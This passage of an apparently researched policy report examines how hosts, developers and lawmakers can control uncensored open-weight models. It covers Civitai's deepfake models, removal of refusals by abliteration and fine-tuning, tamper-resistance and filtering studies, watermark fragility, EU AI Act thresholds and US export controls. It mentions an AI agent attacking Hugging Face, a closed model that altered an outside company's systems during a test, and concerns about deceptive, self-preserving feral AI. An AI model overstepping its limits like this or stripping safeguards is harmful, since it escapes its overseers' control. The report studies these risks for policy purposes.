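Banning a whole category may do little if the ban is poorly enforced, as happened on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of particular people, most of them on Civitai. They had been downloaded just under 15 million times since the site's launch in November 2022, or roughly 430 times each. The researchers examined over 2,000 of the models in detail and found that 96% targeted women. Some targets were Instagram users without large followings. Platforms' terms ostensibly prohibited fake sexual images of particular people, but the researchers found loopholes and little enforcement.

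Payment companies had more effect than those terms. Their pressure led Civitai to announce in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, and it gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files. Users had already started organizing an archive on Discord. They copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). An index site helped people find the copies.

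If the two counts cover similar models, about one in seven of the deepfake models reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest may be on other sites or private disks, and some may be gone. It is also unclear how many of Civitai's users went on to download the models from Hugging Face, since there are no download figures for the re-uploads to compare with the earlier 15 million. The ban did remove the models from the site where most people had been getting them, so it may well have reduced their use even though thousands survived.

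Civitai's advance notice was fair to uploaders, but it gave the archivists time to save copies. A sudden ban would have let them save fewer, but it would also have caught people with harmless models unprepared. The payment companies could put pressure on Civitai because it needed to take payments, but they don't have that influence over a volunteer archive that charges nothing.

### Existence, effort and first choices

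Removing a model from a hosting platform could end the model's existence, make it harder to find, or change which model a new user finds first. These effects are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

Neither the Triangle104 case nor the Civitai case shows that a removal wiped out a popular model, and some people now prepare for removals. LibreAGI is a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server. A Korean description, *LibreAGI* (2026), reports that 23 of the 33 entries in its catalogue on 30 November were abliterated models. Members earn four times the normal credit for sharing a model with only one copy left. The repositories the archive took its models from were all still on Hugging Face, so for now it is a backup. Another project, Pirate Face, promises links to models that "can never be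 taken down" (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*).

That promise is too strong, because a torrent works only while someone with the file stays online. On the listing site llama.garden, visitors can report that nobody is sharing a model any more. Conversions also disappear for reasons unrelated to their content. In *QUANTING UPDATE*, a discussion among redistributors, participants talk about deleting old conversions because of Hugging Face's storage limits, and one warns that old models may become "hard or impossible to find". Few people publish conversions in the EXL3 format, so most models in that format have no substitute. Obscure derivatives may therefore disappear more often because of Hugging Face's storage rules than because of its content policy.

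There is better evidence that removals make models harder to get. When the developer of Ornith 1.0 deleted a 4-bit file from Hugging Face, the model's listing in Olares Market, an app store, stopped working, and the store had to withdraw that version temporarily, as a user and the company discussed in *Model Consoles*. A determined user could have found another file, but people who relied on the store lost the easy option. LibreAGI is also a poor substitute for a public page because new members must be invited or apply.

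The size of this effect depends heavily on how soon the platform acts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a derivative gets 1,000 downloads a month and 90% of potential users give up if its usual address stops working. If the platform removes it after three months, it will have 3,900 downloads by the end of the year instead of 12,000. If the platform waits ten months, it will have 10,200. A platform would have to act even sooner to have the same effect on a model that attracts most of its users soon after release.

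Removal can therefore greatly reduce a derivative's fitness even if many copies survive. A dog breeder can likewise select against aggression without eliminating every aggressive dog, as long as calmer dogs leave more puppies. But removal offers little protection if a model is dangerous enough that one determined user could do great harm with it, because that user is the least likely to give up looking for a copy.

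Platforms could also influence which models new users choose without deleting anything. Hugging Face can unrank a model, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes tags that warn users about a model's intended audience. These measures give archivists less reason to organize because the file stays available. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's large share of applications mainly to its place in Ollama's registry, which suggests that an easy default matters. But there is no direct evidence of how reducing an uncensored model's visibility affects its downloads. Hugging Face could test this by unranking a random half of a group of similar derivatives and comparing the two halves' downloads.

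### Why a host might leave them up

In the same newsletter, Hugging Face argues that openness decentralizes power over AI, and admits that it also means less control over risks. The company had a more practical reason to value open models in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent attacked its systems with tens of thousands of actions. Its security team first tried a leading American model, whose safeguards interfered with the defence, and then turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). This is a good argument for open-weight models that security teams can run themselves, but a weaker one for uncensored derivatives, because the model that helped was Z.ai's own release and not a hobbyist's altered version.

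Researchers also need to study how safety training fails. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, which led to abliteration. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the results. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Arditi wants a middle way in which users can customize models without removing nearly all their limits. Alan Woodward, a security expert who worries about free distribution, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. None of these uses requires a public download page. A host could restrict access to people who explain why they need a model, though it would then have to judge their explanations.

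Mistaken deletions are another problem. About 30% of the repositories that 10a Labs found were irrelevant, so a host that deleted everything matching the same search would have deleted over 5,000 by mistake. Even a much better detector would make many errors, because uncensored models are so rare. If it correctly flagged 99% of 12,000 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 3.26 million models on the platform, it would flag about 11,900 uncensored models and 32,600 others. Nearly three quarters of the models it flagged would be false positives.

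A host could avoid most of these errors by having people review the accounts that matter most, since three of them published half of the compressed versions. But closing an account would remove all of its models. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000, and only a small share of them are uncensored.

GitHub's rules suggest a more careful approach. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub judges a project in context, including how its developers configured and marketed it. For security research that could also help attackers, GitHub promises in *Active Malware or Exploits* to make restrictions temporary where feasible and to let owners appeal.

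Judging models in context takes time and gives a private company's employees a lot of discretion. Hugging Face once removed models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder said one of them broke the underlying software's licence, which has a rule against political uses, but 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that similar models of Joe Biden were still on the site.

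## What control does the original developer keep?

Hugging Face can remove a derivative only after someone has made and uploaded it. The original developer has the only copies until it publishes the weights, so before then it can test the model, change it or decide not to release it. After publication, it can do little about existing copies except try to trace them, but it still decides what to publish next.

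### Testing what others could make of a model

People who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to release learns little about the versions others will make. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

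Additional training nearly eliminated the model's refusals and left its other abilities largely intact. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline, an ability that testing only the released model would not have revealed.

The altered model still did worse on all but one of OpenAI's main biology tests than o3, the company's own closed model, which it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek-R1. The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking ability, and the model couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

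Such a test can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so someone else might be able to make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. A better method may also appear years later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten popular model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and finds such tests only in OpenAI's, though the others may have run some without reporting them. In July 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 975 billion weights (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it trained versions of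 Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and that these gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did.

Both companies gave a lot of weight to whether their model would add to what people could already download. That makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. But each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. If each of ten models is 3% more capable than the best before it, and each developer considers 3% acceptable, the last is 34% more capable than the original baseline. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this problem.

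*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework in November with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The framework also explains that tests should assume a well-resourced attacker even if most holders are amateurs, because once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and shared the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

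### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that no longer refuses requests is dangerous only if it has learned dangerous information. Training a model to refuse leaves that information in place, so a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without documents about the biology most relevant to weapons.

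Their filter first searched every document and flagged those with at least two terms from a list. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then decide which flagged documents to keep. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

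The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but on the relevant biology they did no better than guessing when they weren't shown a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give them the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

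The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. Computing power is therefore a small obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect data is a bigger one. The research dataset they used, along with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering works best against people without expert knowledge, who are also the people a model with that knowledge would help most.

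Filtering has two important gaps. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a scientific paper, so a model that can search the web may recover some of what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user with the same search tool could often find the material without the model. Second, filtering seems to work for specific technical knowledge, which may appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies. A model can learn to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests from almost any text.

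The second gap matters for the argument about feral AI. Deception and self-preservation look more like tendencies than facts, and copying oneself to another computer mostly takes ordinary programming skill. A developer probably couldn't filter these out without ruining the model for the work people want from it. Casper and colleagues raise a similar doubt about hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

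OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is only weak evidence against filtering. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. But halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer randomly discards half of the documents in the dataset, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five remains.

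It is less clear whether filtering works on a model the size of Inkling, which is more than a hundred times larger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. Thinking Machines considers the method promising but warns that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. Another approach is to store certain abilities in separate modules during training and leave those modules out of the published weights. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

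### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers could also try to make safety training harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and often report that their models withstand thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best ones last only a few hundred steps.

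*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences under the same conditions. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of alteration and tried 40 combinations of settings for each. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for specific and convincing help. An alteration counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge isn't very dangerous.

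Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the alterations. Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The most resistant of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but hardening had also cut its general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Few people would download such a model when the ordinary Llama is available. A safeguard that makes a model much worse therefore protects very little, because users will make their derivatives from other models.

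The defences did better against a much weaker attack. In one Qwen model, a carefully tuned defence reduced the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful because people also weaken refusals by accident when fine-tuning a model for some harmless purpose. A modest defence might prevent some of these accidents and so keep more derivatives close to the model the developer tested, but it would not stop people who make uncensored models on purpose.

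Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter. Hossain and colleagues studied defences that make a model refuse requests, rather than defences that keep it from learning certain information, so their results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

### Releasing in stages and under licence

A developer can also give people access in stages before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group that can use the model only through an API, then opening the API to the public under monitoring. The developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, as Thinking Machines does through its service Tinker. At each stage, the developer can still cut off a user, withdraw the model, or decide not to move to the next stage.

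Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had security partners test the model, then gave more people access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write the framework that presents this as an example. The staged release gave defenders a head start but gave Z.ai no lasting control. The company announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and by early October versions with its refusals removed were on Hugging Face. The benefit of the delay depends on how many weaknesses defenders fixed in the meantime.

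Some delays are short. Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July but held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. It released those weights by the end of the month.

Licences are supposed to preserve some control after release. They work best on large companies, which have lawyers and can't easily hide. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes a clause in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot can check this by looking at the product. A ban on harmful use is much harder to enforce, because it applies mainly to people the developer can't see.

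There is little direct evidence on how many people obey these licences, but uploaders often don't pass the terms on when they copy models. Derivatives' licence labels tend to become more permissive, and Tse and colleagues cite a May 2026 study in which use restrictions did not reliably survive when people re-uploaded derivatives. A user who never sees a restriction can hardly comply with it deliberately, so the developer's influence probably weakens with each re-upload, even among people who mean to follow the rules.

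Some developers ask for very little. Someone who removes Inkling's refusals, for example, doesn't break its Apache 2.0 licence by doing so.

### Tracing derivatives

To find out where its model has gone, a developer can add a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model. For example, it can train the model to behave unusually in response to a trigger only the developer knows, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. A text watermark marks the model's output, usually by slightly changing how software picks each word. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch that software off, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build the watermark into the weights.

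Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning or merging. People do all three for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Some fingerprints in the weights are more robust, but a determined person can still defeat them.

Researchers can also recognize a derivative that carries no deliberate mark by comparing its weights with those of possible parents, as *modelDNA* does. A developer looking only for its own model's descendants would have to compare that model once with each public model on Hugging Face, including new ones added every day. That is a lot of work, but much less than tracing the ancestry of every model on the platform.

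Comparing weights doesn't show whether one model has influenced another through its output. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling isn't a derivative of Kimi, but it may well have picked up some of Kimi's tendencies.

All of these methods need a model or its output to examine, so they miss copies that people use privately. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also watch for abuse of similar closed models, monitor derivatives on public platforms and share warnings with one another. They admit this won't give developers a full view. Developers might still learn a good deal about public derivatives, since a few redistributors publish many of the convenient versions.

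A developer that finds a derivative still has no power over it, but can ask the platform to remove the file or, if the uploader broke the licence, threaten to sue. It may sometimes achieve more by competing. Developers have left most of the conversion work to volunteers. A developer that released convenient versions on the first day could supply many of the users who take whatever is easiest to install. It could also include a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anyone can turn this program off, but Tse and colleagues think it would still prevent some accidental misuse.

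The framework covers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues deliberately left out the risk of humans losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would presumably object, since open weights are central to their case for an ecosystem scenario. The evidence may also be missing because few people have looked for it. Thinking Machines had an outside group test Inkling for scheming and sabotage, but it reports testing the versions without refusals only for dangerous knowledge and skills. If derivatives became more deceptive or harder to shut down, developers who monitor only for misuse could easily overlook it.

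### Choosing what to publish next

A developer can't take back weights it has already published, but it can withhold those of its next model. By mid-2026 several had started to do so, according to Alderson. Meta, whose Llama models were once the most popular starting point for fine-tuning, did not publish the weights of its new model, Muse Spark. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment, apparently Meta's own, that a model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Alibaba began to release some models through its API first and others only through the API. Moonshot and the French company Mistral kept publishing weights but attached conditions to commercial use.

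Other developers became more open or stayed that way. DeepSeek moved to a more permissive licence, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after its staged release. Moonshot later published Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model to date, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Thinking Machines and Amazon also published large models. Chinese developers may not always be free to publish their weights. Beijing has drafted export controls, which CNAS, an American think tank, sees as a possible change in China's policy on open weights.

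Alderson worried that within a year most of the best open-weight model families might be closed. That had not happened by December 2026, when the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one. So far, when a company stops publishing its weights, people mostly copy other companies' models instead. Nearly all the leading developers would have to stop publishing to cut off the supply.

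But people who build on published models depend on those decisions. At least six national AI projects, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, are based wholly or partly on Mistral's models, according to Consensus Drift. They can keep the versions they have indefinitely. If Mistral stopped publishing, though, they would have to find another developer or train a new model themselves, which few could afford. Fine-tuning and merging can improve an old model, but they haven't replaced the expensive training that produces a new generation.

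Published weights don't degrade, so Llama 3.1 is as capable now as when Meta released it. People lose interest in a model only because newer ones do more or cost less to run. That is why people who fine-tune models have mostly moved from Llama to Qwen, though this shift doesn't show how many people still run the old models.

The original developer keeps some control over later derivatives by releasing new models. When users move to a new model, the developer has again chosen the size, the training data, the original refusals and most of the abilities that the next derivatives will inherit. If the developer has filtered out some dangerous knowledge, nearly all of those derivatives will start without that knowledge. The developer's position is a little like that of a company selling hybrid maize, whose customers mostly buy new seed every year because saved seed gives a poorer and less uniform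 crop. But the developer has less control over its users, because a model can be copied perfectly forever and they will come back only if the next one is worth having.

This influence is weakest over people who don't need a better model. People still download old search models in enormous numbers because the models do their job well enough. Similarly, a model that can help with a particular crime may lose nearly all its other users to newer models but remain just as useful to a criminal, or become more useful if someone finds a better way to fine-tune it.

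## Can law make holders answerable for what they copy?

When a criminal keeps using an old model despite newer releases, stopping that person is normally a job for the law. Legislators can place duties on anyone between the first release and the final use, but a duty has little effect if nobody can find the person who owes it or if that person lives where the law doesn't apply.

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. Someone in country A, using a pseudonym, modifies a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uploads it to a host in country B. A user in country C downloads the model, runs it on a home computer and uses it to write ransomware that locks a clinic's patient records.

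### Who can be found, and what they owe

| Party | Can authorities identify them? | EU rules | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publisher | Nearly always | AI Act duties, lighter for most open-source models | A voluntary review that apparently leaves out open weights |
| Modifier | Often not | Usually none under the AI Act | None specific to models |
| Host | Yes | Must act on illegal content it knows about | Broad protection from suits over users' uploads |
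| Deployer | Yes, if it sells a product | Labelling duties and bans on some uses | Ordinary consumer and liability law |
| User | Usually only after causing harm | Mostly ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law |

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. If authorities identify one anonymous uploader in a thousand, a €50,000 fine has an expected cost of €50. A company that publishes under its own name can expect to pay nearly the full amount.

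The company that first publishes a model is easy to find because it wants the credit. The EU's AI Act calls this company the model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. A provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

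Someone who releases a model free under an open-source licence normally needs only the copyright policy and the summary. A developer of such a model based outside the EU doesn't need a representative there either, so regulators may have nobody local to pursue. These exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, though the last duty achieves little once the weights are public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines became possible on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

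A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a model with 31 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a quarter of the threshold. Many models that people run at home are probably below it.

Hosts are just as easy to find, but when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the host. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with illegal content once they know about it. But an uncensored model isn't illegal in itself, so a complaint about one may not oblige the host to act. In the US, Section 230 largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, although it is unclear how far this covers models. Hosts therefore remove uncensored models mostly under their own rules.

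Companies that deploy a model in a product have customers and usually a bank account, so authorities can find them too. Since 2 August 2026, these companies have had to tell people in the EU when they are talking to a chatbot, and to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who run a model at home are harder to find, so police usually have to trace them from a crime.

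### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it uses computing power. A modifier becomes a provider if

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original.

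A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

For the 31-billion-weight model, the limit for becoming a provider is about 9.3 × 10²³ operations. Training all 31 billion weights on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The limit is nearly 17,000 times higher. Abliteration, merging and quantization need little or no training. By this test, therefore, neither the modifier in country A nor a redistributor such as mradermacher is a provider.

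The indicator measures how much work someone did, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Lermen and colleagues' cheap removal of Llama 2's safety training, for example, would fall far below the threshold. The Commission describes the criterion as only indicative, so it could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. But its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines as crossing the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

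Small modifications can also add up without making anyone responsible. If ten people in turn each train a model further, using a tenth of the computing that trained the original, the final model has had twice as much training as the first, but none of the ten has become a provider.

Even crossing the threshold wouldn't achieve much in a case like this one. A modifier's duties cover only the modification. If the model has no systemic risk and the modifier releases it free under an open-source licence, they need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data they added, neither of which concerns refusals. The Act can cover free models, but only those supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so it may not cover a hobbyist.

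The Commission set the threshold high so that most people can adapt models without taking on these duties. This is reasonable, because most fine-tuning is harmless and paperwork would mainly burden people who use their real names. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and says it may change its approach.

The guidelines may also leave more responsibility with the original developer than they seem to. One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as removing refusals. If regulators read the guidelines this way, developers of the most capable models would have to test altered versions of them, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Authorities can find these developers, who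 can still change or withhold the model before publication. Nobody has a comparable duty for models without systemic risk.

### A ban on a kind of use

By contrast, the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, depends on what a system produces and doesn't require regulators to work out how much computing went into it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

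The deal that EU negotiators reached in May covered deployers and companies that market either a system for making such images or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The adopted text forbids anyone from placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

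The part about safety measures could have the widest effect. Most of the image-editing tools that AI Forensics tested made fake nudes on request. A company that sells access to such a tool can screen requests and images on its own servers. The reasonable standard is less clear for a developer that publishes the weights, because holders can disable most safeguards. Regulators might accept that the developer did what it could, or decide that a safeguard anyone can remove isn't reasonable. The second reading would make it legally risky to publish almost any capable image model in the EU.

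The ban is also limited to AI systems, and a file of weights is a model. Under the AI Act, a model normally becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. A website that undresses people in uploaded photos is clearly a system, but a small adapter file that makes an image model imitate one actress may not be, even if that is its only purpose. The Act also doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so holding someone liable for making such images at home may require ordinary criminal law.

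The ban is probably most useful against businesses. A nudification app needs customers and payments, and Civitai's experience with payment companies suggests that this dependence makes a service easy to pressure. Most people who would use such an app probably couldn't set up an image model themselves, so closing the apps could prevent a lot of abuse even though the models remain available.

### What export controls can reach

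In the United States, much of the debate in 2026 was about export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the exemption, which covers any "published" model, meaning one available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Officials reasoned that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration soon announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

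Because of the exemption, a developer that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to the whole world without one. The exemption had a practical reason, since the government can't stop people from exporting a file that is already everywhere. But the rule therefore placed no limit on the decision to publish weights, which nobody can reverse.

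On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a way to bypass their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the order the first US export control on an AI model itself. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

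The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Even so, the order took effect within hours because Anthropic had the weights. The same order about GLM-5.2 would have been useless because Z.ai couldn't have switched off other people's copies.

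Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is hardware. A government can restrict sales of the chips developers need to train the next model, and perhaps foreign customers' access to the servers that run the largest models. Neither restriction would affect the user in country C, whose model runs on an ordinary computer.

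The US government also weighed measures against Chinese developers themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions. SiliconANGLE says a listing would effectively have banned American companies from using the models without a licence. But the Entity List normally restricts what people supply to a listed company, so its effect on weights that users had already downloaded is doubtful.

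### What a ban would involve

A ban could forbid developers to publish weights, hosts to offer them, cloud companies to run them, businesses to use them, or anyone to possess them. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and much of the technology industry united against it.

More than 270 companies and organisations signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July. They argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep the market competitive, and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also argue that defenders need advanced models they can study and adapt, because attackers already use comparable AI. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying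 on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to defend itself in July, which supports the point about defenders. The signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections based on demonstrated harm. That rule is sensible for products a company can recall, but copies of published weights will already have spread by the time anyone demonstrates harm.

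The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Ollama, LM Studio, Unsloth and Venice. These companies host, convert, recommend or sell many of the models discussed in earlier sections, so a law on distribution would have to cover them. They would probably resist such a law, though their opposition doesn't show that it would be bad.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter and wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they depend on closed models, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

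Many people took this to mean that Anthropic wanted a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it in a company statement, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban on business use would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train models on a competitor's output on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

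Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from easily obtained materials, while developing a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants tests to settle such questions before models are released. Anthropic would gain commercially if its open competitors faced expensive tests, but the tests would cover its own models too.

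In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) accepts that mandatory tests would accomplish little if developers could publish a model that failed. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety review. Meta plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, and MacCarthy sees no reason to give it less scrutiny than its closed predecessor, which altered an outside company's systems during a test.

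One objection is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model after it has passed testing. MacCarthy replies that people can strip them from closed models too. This isn't very convincing, since a company can detect an attack on a model it hosts. A better answer would be to test the stripped version as well.

MacCarthy is more persuasive about enforcement. Laws against guns and child abuse images make both harder to get, even though they face the usual objection that criminals will ignore a ban. People mostly obtain weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. An outlawed model would survive, but ordinary companies would avoid it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, likewise says that firms providing access to models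 are often best placed to act.

However, this works better for large models than for small ones. Someone who wants to run a model with a trillion weights probably has to rent a server, and the cloud company could check who they are and what they run. The 31-billion-weight model needs only a good graphics card. A host also has to recognize an outlawed model. Platforms can automatically recognize known child abuse images even after someone has resized them, but quantization changes nearly every byte of a model file, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A host would therefore need ancestry tests like *modelDNA* and a legal definition of how close a derivative has to be to the original for the ban to cover it.

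A ban in one country could also push users toward models from other countries. An article in Just Security argues that closing American open models probably wouldn't slow China down, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups worldwide to build on Chinese models instead. This is a strong objection to a general ban on publishing, but a weaker one to a ban on the few models that fail a test, unless Chinese developers publish equally dangerous ones.

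On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) had set out a fuller position in August. The group wants the government to help companies check where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, and to let agencies buy products built on open models. It also wants responsibility to depend on how an organisation deploys and governs a system, whether or not the weights are open.

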